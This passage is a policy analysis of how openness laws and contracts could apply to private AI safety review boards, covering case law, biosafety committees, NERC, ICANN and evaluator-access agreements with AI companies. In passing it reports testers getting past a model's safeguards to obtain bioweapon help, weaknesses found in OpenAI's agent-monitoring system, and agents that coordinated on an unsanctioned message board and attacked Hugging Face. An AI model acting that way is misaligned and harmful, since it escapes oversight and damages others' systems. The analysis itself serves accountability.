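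The department clearly used the committee's advice. But the U.S. Supreme Court called "utilize" a "woolly verb" and said a literal reading would require a charter and detailed minutes whenever a president consulted his own party about cabinet posts. The justices traced the word to a 1962 order that covered private groups only while the government used them as it used its own committees. No administration had applied that order to the bar association. The majority still found the question close, and the decisive consideration was that a broader reading might interfere with the president's constitutional power to nominate judges.

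That last concern would not arise with advice on AI safety, so a challenger could argue that the case applies only to judges. Later courts have not limited it that way. According to a rulemaking notice from GPO, the federal government's printer, their decisions shifted the emphasis to "actual management and control" by the executive branch. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) now defines "utilized" in nearly the same terms. It also excludes meetings at which an agency helps the private sector develop guidance for itself, which fairly describes what the White House might do with SAFA.

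The Act would probably not cover SAFA, even if its staff briefed the White House regularly. SAFA would write rules for companies, whereas the Act concerns advice to officials. The companies also plan to run it without government oversight, and Hassabis had proposed it before the White House told the three companies to agree on standards. A challenger's best argument would be that this instruction prompted SAFA's creation, since the 1989 opinion stressed that the bar association's committee was formed privately and not at the government's prompting.

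The challenger would also have to sue the right defendant. According to a Justice Department brief, a federal district court dismissed a suit against the bar association itself in 1986, holding that the Act gives private parties no right to sue a private body that the federal government neither established nor financed.

By contrast, the Act could apply to the ten-member AI safety committee that Trump said he was considering. If he set it up to advise him, he would have "established" it, and the Act would cover it unless Congress had provided an exemption.

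### Connecticut's four factors

Some states use a functional-equivalence test to decide whether a private body is close enough to government to count as part of it. The best-known version comes from the Connecticut Supreme Court's decision in *Board of Trustees of Woodstock Academy v. Freedom of Information Commission* (1980).

Woodstock had no public high school. The town paid for its children to attend Woodstock Academy, which the legislature had chartered in 1802 and whose former pupils elected its trustees. When local taxpayers asked for its financial records, the academy replied that it was a private corporation. The court looked at four things:

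1. Whether the body performs a governmental function. The academy provided the free secondary education that the state constitution guarantees.
2. How much government money it receives. Three towns supplied just over 95% of its operating costs.
3. How far government is involved in it or regulates it. The state board of education examined and certified the school.
4. Whether government created it. The legislature had done so, for the sole purpose of running a school for the area.

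All four factors indicated that the academy was equivalent to a public agency, so it had to open its records to the public. The test is now part of Connecticut's statute, which covers a private body "to the extent" that it is equivalent to a public agency. The Connecticut General Assembly (2020) notes that the law then applies to meetings as well as records.

In 1991 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the state's Humane Society was not a public agency, although it had a legislative charter. The court explained that no single factor is essential or conclusive. State funding alone is not enough, according to Inside Investigator's article on a more recent dispute, *Despite high level of state funding BHCA is not subject to FOIA*. A role in public decisions is not enough either. In *Gould v. Freedom of Information Commission*, the majority concluded that a panel that arbitrated teachers'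 contracts under a state law was neither a public agency nor equivalent to one, though Espinosa dissented.

For AI, two cases about private inspectors are more relevant than the school case. The first concerned the National Capital Medical Foundation, which reviewed medical care under contract with the government. A federal trial court found that the foundation was an agency because it received federal money, had a decision-making role and was closely regulated. The Woodstock opinion relied partly on that ruling before a federal appeals court reversed it in 1981. In the second case, Connecticut's Appellate Court held in 2000 that Envirotest, which ran the state's vehicle-emissions tests under contract, was not equivalent to a public agency.

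Connecticut has a separate rule for large contracts. If an agency pays a private body more than $2.5 million to perform a governmental function, the contract must entitle the agency to copies of the related records and state that those records are subject to the public-records law. The rule applies even if the contractor doesn't count as an agency, which avoids the difficulty in *Forsham*.

### Delegated power in Florida and California

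Florida's public-records law covers private businesses "acting on behalf of any public agency". The state's courts distinguish between a firm that provides a service to an agency and one that does the agency's job in its place. In 1992 the Florida Supreme Court held that the files of architects hired by a school board were not public records, after weighing nine factors, many of them similar to Connecticut's. In 1999 it held that a private non-profit that had taken over a public hospital had to comply with both the records law and the open-meeting law. The court didn't need to weigh the nine factors because the public hospital authority had delegated its own function.

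Under this approach, an assessor that advised a Florida agency on AI would resemble the architects. If the agency delegated the entire decision about whether a model was safe enough for state use, the assessor would be more like the hospital operator.

California's rules depend on the level of government. The Brown Act, the open-meeting law for local bodies, covers a private organisation's governing board if an elected local body created the organisation to exercise powers it could lawfully delegate. It also covers the board if the organisation receives money from a local agency whose elected body has appointed one of its own members as a voting director. The state's public-records law covers the same organisations. In 1999 a California appeals court applied the Brown Act to a for-profit company that ran a coal terminal in the port of Los Angeles, because the city had helped create it.

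California's Bagley-Keene Act covers a multi-member body that exercises authority delegated by another state body. It also covers a board run by a private corporation if a state body helps fund the board and has a representative on it. Neither rule would cover a safety board that a laboratory set up with its own money and directors.

### Designation in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, ministers can decide in advance that public-records law covers a private body. Section 5 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 allows a minister to designate the body as a public authority by order if it appears to exercise functions of a public nature, or if it has a contract with a public authority to provide a service that is one of that authority's functions. The minister must consult the body first, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

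Ministers have rarely used the power. The first designations took effect in 2011 and covered the Association of Chief Police Officers, the Financial Ombudsman Service and UCAS, which handles university applications. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway track, followed in 2015. The police association is the closest precedent for an industry body such as SAFA, because it was a private company through which senior officers agreed national policing policy.

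Designation makes clear that the Act applies to a body, but the order must specify which of the body's public functions are covered. UCAS, for example, has to answer requests about its admissions service but not about unrelated commercial work. The Act also gives no right to attend meetings.

A minister could use section 5 to bring a private AI review board under the Act. Some records might be available even without that step, because the Act treats information that a contractor holds on a public authority's behalf as the authority's own. If Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, paid a firm to store its test results, the public could request them from the institute. This rule is broader than the one in *Forsham*, but the Act's exemptions would still apply to the results.

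### Court review without a right to records

A private body outside the openness laws may still have to defend a decision in court. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the English Court of Appeal held that a private regulator was subject to judicial review because it performed a public function.

The Takeover Panel enforced the City of London's code on company takeovers. It had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it judged, but the government relied on it, and firms that defied it could suffer serious consequences. Datafin, a company bidding for a printing business, complained that a rival bidder had broken the code. When the Panel rejected the complaint, Datafin went to court. The judges held that they could review the Panel's decisions because the Panel performed a public duty within a wider system of government regulation. Datafin still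 lost, because the Panel had not acted unlawfully.

In 2018 the English Court of Appeal refused to review the work of KPMG, an accounting firm that the bank Barclays had appointed to check its compensation offers to customers. The financial regulator had insisted on an independent reviewer, and Barclays could not make an offer without KPMG's approval, but the court treated KPMG's role as private, arising from its contract with the bank. An assessor hired by an AI company would be in much the same position, even if a regulator had demanded the assessment.

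When someone claims that a private body has violated constitutional rights, American courts ask a different question, which is whether the body counts as part of the state. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had designated a private non-profit organisation to run Manhattan's public-access television channels. Two producers claimed that it had violated their right to free speech by suspending them over a film that criticised it. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that designation and heavy regulation did not make the organisation part of the state, and that running such channels was not something that government had traditionally and exclusively done.

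A private AI safety board would easily avoid that last test. Frontier model testing is only a few years old, and companies have done it from the start, so it is not a traditional and exclusive task of government. A developer that a board treated unfairly would therefore struggle to claim a constitutional right to a hearing. The dissenters in *Halleck* thought the city had handed over its constitutional responsibilities along with the public-access channels. Their view would help a developer most if a legislature gave a public agency the job of clearing models and the agency then passed it to a private board.

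Even if a body is private for constitutional purposes under *Halleck*, a legislature can still require it by statute to operate openly, including by publishing its records.

### Three AI bodies under the Connecticut test

No court has applied Connecticut's four factors to an AI safety board, so the table and the predictions below it are analysis. They assume that Connecticut's law applied to all three bodies.

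| Factor | SAFA as planned | Assessor hired by one laboratory | Body designated under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental function | Arguable: it would set standards and might test models | Weak: it serves a private client | Fairly strong: the state gives its assessments an official role |
| Government funding | None planned | None for this work | Probably little |
| Government involvement or regulation | Low | Low | Substantial, through designation |
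| Created by government | No | No | No, though the state creates its role |
| Probable result | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered, but a close case |

Only the first factor would be in dispute for SAFA. Its case against coverage would be harder to make if it took over work that a public agency now does. 李 reports that some in the working group want to add further tests to those that CAISI already runs, which would supplement CAISI's work without replacing it. FINRA, on which SAFA is modeled, has much closer ties to government and is still not subject to the federal FOIA.

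It is fairly clear that open-meeting and public-records laws do not ordinarily reach the hired assessor. They could cover its work on one project if a public agency paid for that work and supervised it closely, since Connecticut's law applies only "to the extent" that a body is equivalent to an agency.

The body designated under SB 813 is the hardest to classify. A requester could argue that the state chose it to make judgements for the public and could revoke that role. The body would answer that Envirotest was not covered, even though it did official inspections under a direct contract with the state. Under that precedent, the body is probably not covered either, unless the state controlled its daily work.

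A Florida court might decide the other way if it concluded that the body was doing a state agency's job in the agency's place. In California, where SB 813 would apply, the answer would depend largely on who made the designation. The Bagley-Keene Act's delegation rule applies only when a multi-member state body has delegated its authority, so a designation by a single official would probably not trigger it. The legislature could remove the doubt by writing openness requirements into the bill.

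## What open-meeting rules can be imposed on a private board?

A private board that no open-meeting law covers can still be required to meet in public as a condition of official designation or public funding, by contract, or under its own charter or bylaws. The strength of the requirement depends on who can enforce it and who can repeal it.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it |
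|---|---|---|
| Condition of designation | The agency that gave the board its official role | The legislature, or the agency if it wrote the condition itself |
| Condition of public funding | The funder | The funder; a recipient can also escape by giving up the money |
| Contract | The parties, and outsiders only if the contract gives them that right | The parties together |
| Charter or bylaw | Usually the board's own members or directors | Whoever holds the power to amend it, often the founding company |

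Suppose the company's contract with the review board in the hospital example required open meetings. If the board then closed its meetings, the hospital normally could not enforce the requirement, because it is not a party to the contract. The company could, but it may be content with closed meetings. A contract works better when the party that can enforce it wants openness, as when a government department buys the model and makes public review meetings a term of the purchase.

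### Biosafety committees and the funding condition

The longest experience with a funding condition comes from institutional biosafety committees, which laboratories set up to decide whether their experiments with engineered genetic material may go ahead and how they must contain them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published its first guidelines on such work in July 1976. According to Argonne National Laboratory, a 1978 revision required at least a fifth of each committee's members, and no fewer than two, to be outside representatives.

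The current NIH Guidelines require at least five members but no longer set a share for outsiders. At least two members must have no other tie to the institution, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not help review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. Once an institution accepts any NIH support for this type of research, the rules cover all such research there, whoever funds it. They apply to private companies too. Integral Molecular's *Institutional BioSafety Committee Notes* (2026), for example, are the minutes of a Philadelphia biotechnology company's committee.

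NIH encourages institutions to hold open meetings where privacy and proprietary interests allow, but does not require it. An institution can go further in its own rules. William & Mary, a state university in Virginia, requires its committee to meet in public, subject to the same two interests, and to act only when an unaffiliated member is present. The university could drop both rules without breaking the Guidelines.

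Institutions must post online the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 and keep them there for at least five years. For decades before that, people had to request them. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, the minutes must include who attended, whether the meeting was open or closed and why, the major motions, and the committee's reasons. They need not attribute remarks to individuals. NIH also undertook to publish the committees' rosters from the same date, which give each member's name and role, according to Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes*.

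Committees also may not approve projects by email, because the public could not attend and nobody would take minutes. Many federal boards under the Sunshine Act settle business through such written votes. But committee members may still use email to review papers and poll one another before they meet.

Some institutions hire a commercial committee instead of running their own. WCG's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review for Genetically Modified Vaccines and Gene Transfer Products*, a webinar from one such provider, confirms that the institution chooses which committee reviews a study. This is the company-pays model, and an institution could use it to look for a lenient reviewer. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* sets some limits on this arrangement. The institution doing the research must itself register the committee, accept the committee's authority in writing, and authorize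 someone on site to carry out its directives. The two outside members must be local to the research, so a provider that reviews one trial at many hospitals needs local outside members for each hospital. A draft NIH template (2026) specifies that the minutes belong on the research institution's website, not the provider's.

### Sanctions and compliance

Anyone may report a breach of the Guidelines, but only NIH can punish it. NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for engineered-gene research at the institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval before starting some or all such projects, which is a milder penalty and perhaps easier to use.

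There is little evidence on compliance. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes and reported that many sent nothing useful. *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) still addressed whether an institution could require people to read minutes in an on-site reading room or charge for copies, two obstacles that the move to online posting removes.

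Some institutions follow the new rule. Kansas State University, for example, lists minutes for every month from June 2025 to March 2026. But such examples don't show how many institutions fail to post minutes, and there appears to be no published count. NIH has since made such a count easier. Minutes from MRIGlobal (2026), a research organisation, record that each committee had to register the web address of its minutes with NIH by December 2025. A month can also lack minutes because the meeting was cancelled, so NIH's *Biosafety Committee Minutes Status* lists cancellations by NIH's own committees.

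In August 2026 NIH proposed a broader policy to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open meetings would remain voluntary, and national security would become another reason to close them. Institutions would need an NIH-approved assurance of compliance before doing any covered research, and NIH could withdraw its approval. The draft would also let one member or a small group approve some lower-risk work outside a meeting (NIH 2026, table of changes), but the next minutes would still have to include those approvals.

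A funding condition has more force the more the recipient needs the money. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a separate federal policy of July 2026 under which violators can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years. That would severely harm most university laboratories. A frontier AI company funded by investment and sales could decline the grant, so a condition on government purchases of AI would probably give the state more leverage.

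### How NERC separates open business from secrets

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid, has to meet openness requirements as a condition of its designation. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation for this job. The organisation's rules must provide for reasonable notice, public comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests in developing standards and in its other duties. FERC certified NERC in 2006.

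The bylaws of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) open its board meetings to the public. The board can close a meeting to discuss confidential matters such as personnel, litigation, enforcement cases and details of critical infrastructure. NERC can't remove this bylaw on its own, as an ordinary company could, because changes to its rules need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which must first invite public comment.

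NERC mostly separates the two kinds of business by keeping the general rule public and the facts about particular sites secret. After gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013 and disabled 17 transformers, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC published its draft, took comments and held a ballot in which utilities, large customers and other groups voted in separate segments, so that no group could outvote the rest by numbers alone. The public standard requires grid owners to identify their critical substations, have an unaffiliated expert check the list, and draw up a security plan. The lists and plans stay at the owners' premises, where auditors can inspect them. In the rare case that the text of a standard is itself sensitive, NERC has a separate procedure limited to people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

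An AI board could divide public from private discussion in the same way. It could debate in public how much help with a biological weapon should block a model's release, and discuss in private what a particular model did.

The part closed to the public can grow, though. Until 2020 the public could read notices of cybersecurity violations with the utility's name removed. That year the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to keep such notices entirely confidential, partly because requesters had been using public-records law to obtain the names.

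### The parts of a meeting rule

No AI safety board has yet published a complete meeting rule of this kind. The proposed rule below borrows from the biosafety committees, NERC and the public boards described earlier.

1. Notice. The board announces each meeting a week ahead. It may shorten this only by a recorded vote, with a reason.
2. Agenda. The agenda lists each decision the board expects to make and marks the items it plans to close. An unannounced model can appear under a code name.
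3. Attendance. The minutes name the members present and any company staff, who leave before the members deliberate. At least one member with no tie to the company must be there, which NIH recommends for biosafety committees but does not require.
4. Votes. The minutes show how each member voted. Biosafety minutes often give only totals, as in Nova Southeastern University's *IBC Minutes June 2025* (2025), where two projects each passed by six votes to none. Totals hide who was responsible for a divided decision.
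5. Dissents. A member who loses a vote may attach a short statement. The majority may remove closed material from it but may not otherwise edit it.
6. Minutes. These give the reasons for each decision, any conflicts of interest, and the conditions the company must meet. Biosafety committees typically approve their minutes at the next meeting, which could be weeks after an AI model's release, so the board should publish the vote and the conditions before the release.
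7. Grounds for closing. The board may close an item to protect information that would help someone cause serious harm, genuine trade secrets, personal details or legal advice. A majority must vote to close each item and name the ground. Embarrassment to the company is not a ground.
8. Later release. Every closed item gets a date or an event after which the board publishes the minutes or explains why it still cannot.

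The rule belongs in a document that the company cannot amend alone. Otherwise the company could remove any part of the rule before a difficult meeting.

### A meeting on biological-weapons results

Suppose a board of seven meets on 3 March to consider a model that the company hopes to release on the 24th. An outside assessor has tested whether the model would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In 4 of 50 attempts, the assessor got past the safeguards and obtained useful advice on one difficult step.

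| Item | Session | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| How the assessor designed the tests, and what result would block release | Open | Everything except the test questions |
| Which step the model helped with, and how the testers got past the safeguards | Closed | The subject and the ground for closing; the board reconsiders release every year |
| Whether the company's repair is good enough | Closed for technical details | A general description of the repair and the board's reasons |
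| The planned release date | Closed | Full minutes of this item on the day of release |
| The decision | Open | Each member's vote, the conditions and any dissents, on the same day |

The two main secrets need different treatment. The release date stops being commercially sensitive after three weeks, so the board can set a disclosure date in advance. A method of getting virus-making advice from the model may stay dangerous for years, especially if it also works on other companies' models.

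The board votes five to two to clear the model once the assessor confirms that the repair works. One dissenter thinks three weeks is too short for retesting. In her public statement, she can say that the retesting period is too short for a serious biological risk, without mentioning the weakness or the date. Her technical argument goes into the closed minutes.

Whether to publish the figure of 4 in 50 is harder to decide. Attackers would learn from it that a way past the safeguards exists, though not what it is, but without it outsiders cannot judge whether the five were reckless. The board could reasonably withhold the figure until the assessor has confirmed the repair and then publish it. The board should also hold a closed session on biology for every model, including harmless ones, so that holding one reveals nothing about the model.

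Outsiders still have to trust the board's account of the closed session. An outside specialist could attend and publish an opinion on whether the secrecy was justified. AI companies have already tried something similar with documents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, called the review the first of its kind.

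### Do open meetings stop people speaking frankly?

Members of federal boards have long complained that open meetings discourage frank discussion. The effect might be stronger on a private AI board, because company engineers may volunteer less about a model's faults if a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer can listen.

Some of the best evidence on how openness affects a board's discussions comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed began publishing transcripts about five years after each meeting. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more. The economists concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from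 conformity. Their study concerns word-for-word records of monetary policy meetings, so it is only a rough guide to safety reviews.

Minutes and recorded votes avoid much of this problem. A member can raise a half-formed worry without being quoted, and still has to answer for the vote. The public also seems to make little use of ordinary open meetings. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record that nobody asked to attend in July, and the university recorded the same in November. Two meetings at one university are weak evidence, and an AI board about to clear a controversial model would surely draw a larger audience.

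Minutes can be unreliable because the board writes them. At Virginia Tech, the university's lawyers review the biosafety committee's minutes before they go online. A lawyer may remove a trade secret, but may also soften a sentence that makes the institution look careless. Signed dissents are the best protection against this, because a member who lost the argument has a strong reason to describe it accurately.

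Prompt minutes, named votes and signed dissents are probably enough for a board that reviews one company's unreleased models, since an audience would have to leave for the most important item anyway. The case for open meetings is stronger for SAFA's work on standards, because SAFA would be writing rules for companies that had no part in founding it, and those companies would need to see the final text regardless.

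## Who may see a private board's records, and who decides what it publishes?

Minutes show what a board decided, but judging whether it decided well requires the records on which it based the decision. The public, a regulator, and researchers who took no part in the review may want those records, which are of three kinds. Findings are the reviewer's conclusions. Evidence is the logs, transcripts and test prompts that support them. Terms of engagement are the conditions the reviewer worked under, such as what it could see, whom it could interview and who could cut passages from its report.

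Each audience needs something different, and a sensible starting point would be this:

| Material | The public | A regulator | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | All, without dangerous detail | All, in full | All, without dangerous detail |
| Evidence | Selected examples | Whatever it asks for | Supervised access, so that they can repeat the tests |
| Terms of engagement | In full | In full | In full |

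The terms of engagement are the easiest to publish, since they contain no instructions for making weapons and few trade secrets. They also determine how much weight the findings deserve. It is reassuring if an assessor finds nothing wrong after a year of unrestricted access to a company's systems, but one that finds nothing in two supervised days may not have had enough time.

### What outsiders could publish before September 2026

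In November 2025 OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, and selected evaluation results. Some testers could also read a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. This access let testers examine the models closely but gave them little information about the company.

The company also controlled what they published. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers therefore knew the terms, but not whether the approval process had changed the post. By contrast, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers, as having "no company involvement". Anyone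 can download those models, so METR did not need the developers' permission to test them, and the developers could not demand control over publication in exchange for access.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later said it had repaired every weakness affecting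 its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

During those same weeks, outsiders also investigated the most serious incident of the year. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

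The investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and were then invited back twice, for six days in total. Three people could not read nearly all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

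The report is still the best example of outsiders publishing facts that embarrassed a frontier developer. It includes findings and a frank account of the terms, but the raw messages could not be shared with other researchers, so nobody outside can easily tell whether the AI agents misread them.

### The September pledges

Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Such access would let evaluators pursue any lead they found, instead of reviewing only documents the company had picked.

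The two companies' positions on publication also sounded similar. According to an opinion article in Financial Express, Amodei argued that evaluators should publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI called for editorial independence. Neither statement was a contract, so an evaluator who was later refused access could cite the promise but not enforce it.

Anthropic moved first, and by mid-October it had given six METR researchers employee-level access. It compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that the comparison works against the company, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of settled procedure. Six people, he said, would spend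 most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. This is a fair objection to treating a lack of reported problems as evidence that there are none, but a weaker one to the access itself, because a small team that can choose where to look will probably find more problems than a small team that can't.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a separate agreement.

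| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, chains of thought, test transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
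| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

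None of this amounts to an employee's access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explicitly acknowledges. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member beforehand and decides on every request for further material. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the agreed scope is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this would be a review board's central task.

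Contact with staff is the most restricted form of access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

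A further rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a week in August, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. There are good reasons for the rule, since a casual remark may be mistaken and engineers will talk more freely if they don't expect to see their words in a report. But it also lets the company decide first whether to confirm the facts that documents tend to leave out. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy to hide things. Apollo does have a modest remedy. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

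Transluce takes no money for the pilot and METR takes none for its evaluations, but both accept other support from the companies. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and desks, while METR receives free access and model usage.

The November terms on publication are better than the summer's. In August, METR and Redwood could not have told readers that a redaction existed. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions and their limits in public, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement.

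Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. The public will learn nothing about that model, although outsiders have no other way to study it. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access and redactions go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the same committee, so everyone with a formal role in settling them belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it.

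OpenAI has reasons for caution. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR now has people working with two direct competitors. Conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before an evaluator joins a rival address that risk more directly than a veto over publication, and OpenAI's protocols include some of these measures.

### Why a report to the regulator can stay secret

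Giving the full report to a government agency and relying on public-records law mostly does not avoid these disputes when the material is something a company hands over voluntarily.

The leading example comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own peer-review body, which collected candid reports about safety problems at members' plants. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not share them without the body's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission refused, citing the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

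In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal by seven votes to four. It ruled that commercial information is confidential if the provider gave it voluntarily and would not customarily release it to the public. The commission could have compelled the industry to hand over the reports, and a stricter test would then have applied, but the court would not make it use that power. The majority reasoned that companies will tell a regulator more if they can trust it to keep the information confidential. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that a company could make information confidential simply by keeping it secret long enough to establish a custom.

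The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. Lower courts ordered disclosure because the shops had not proved that it would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The other three justices would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

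In the hospital example, suppose that the company voluntarily gives CAISI the assessor's report on the model that later broke into the hospital's network, and that CAISI promises confidentiality. Under *Forsham*, the report becomes a federal record once CAISI has a copy, but under *Argus Leader*, CAISI could probably withhold most of it. The hospital could argue that parts of the report may not qualify as commercial information, which the exemption covers. CAISI would also have to meet FOIA's foreseeable-harm rule, though courts are still working out what that rule adds in this context. The company would normally get notice of the request and a chance to object, so the hospital should expect a long dispute.

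California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office, and expressly exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with identifying details removed.

A confidential report can still be useful because the regulator can act on it, as the nuclear commission could. But the public cannot see what the regulator knew or judge whether it did enough. An agency that wants the public to know must therefore ask for a publishable version when it receives the confidential one.

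### ICANN's home-made records law

A private body can also give the public a right to request its records even if no law requires it to. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, has done so since 2008. Under its Documentary Information Disclosure Policy, anyone may ask for documents about its operations. ICANN aims to answer within 30 days and posts the request and its answer online. The policy does not require ICANN to create new documents.

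The grounds for refusal are broad. They include:

- documents that would reveal internal deliberations, and drafts;
- trade secrets and other confidential business information;
- material that a government supplied in confidence;
- legal advice, and personnel records;
- information bearing on the security and stability of the internet;
- requests that are unreasonable, excessive or vexatious.

ICANN may release such material anyway if it decides that the public interest outweighs the harm. Under the original policy, it could also refuse a request for a reason not on the list if it thought the harm outweighed the public interest. In 2015 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group that had filed many requests, complained that ICANN could use these grounds to refuse almost anything. A working group from ICANN's community later recommended narrower grounds, and ICANN revised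 the policy in 2023.

A dispute over the domain ending .music shows how ICANN applies the policy to an awkward request. ICANN gives priority to some applicants who represent a community, and several applicants that were denied priority accused ICANN of improperly influencing the firm that scored them. ICANN hired a consultancy, FTI, to investigate, and in December 2017 published FTI's reports, which cleared ICANN. DotMusic, one of the applicants, then asked for the documents FTI had relied on. ICANN pointed to what was already public and refused much of the rest, and its board rejected DotMusic's challenge in 2018. The public could read the findings of a reviewer ICANN had chosen but could not check them against the evidence.

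In 2002 a California court ordered ICANN to let Karl Auerbach, one of its directors, inspect its records, because state law gives directors of non-profit corporations that right. ICANN had wanted him to accept its conditions first. If an AI review board is a separate non-profit in California, a sceptical director may therefore be able to see files that the public can't. Members of an advisory panel would not have this right unless the founding documents gave it to them.

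An AI review board could easily copy ICANN's deadline, its public log of requests and its public-interest test. But at ICANN, the body that holds the documents also decides whether the public interest requires their release, and a review board should not copy that arrangement.

### A workable redaction rule

For reports on AI models, the hardest question is usually what to remove before publication. A contract could settle it in advance with a procedure like this:

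1. The assessor controls its conclusions. The company sees the draft for 14 days, and may correct facts and attach a reply.
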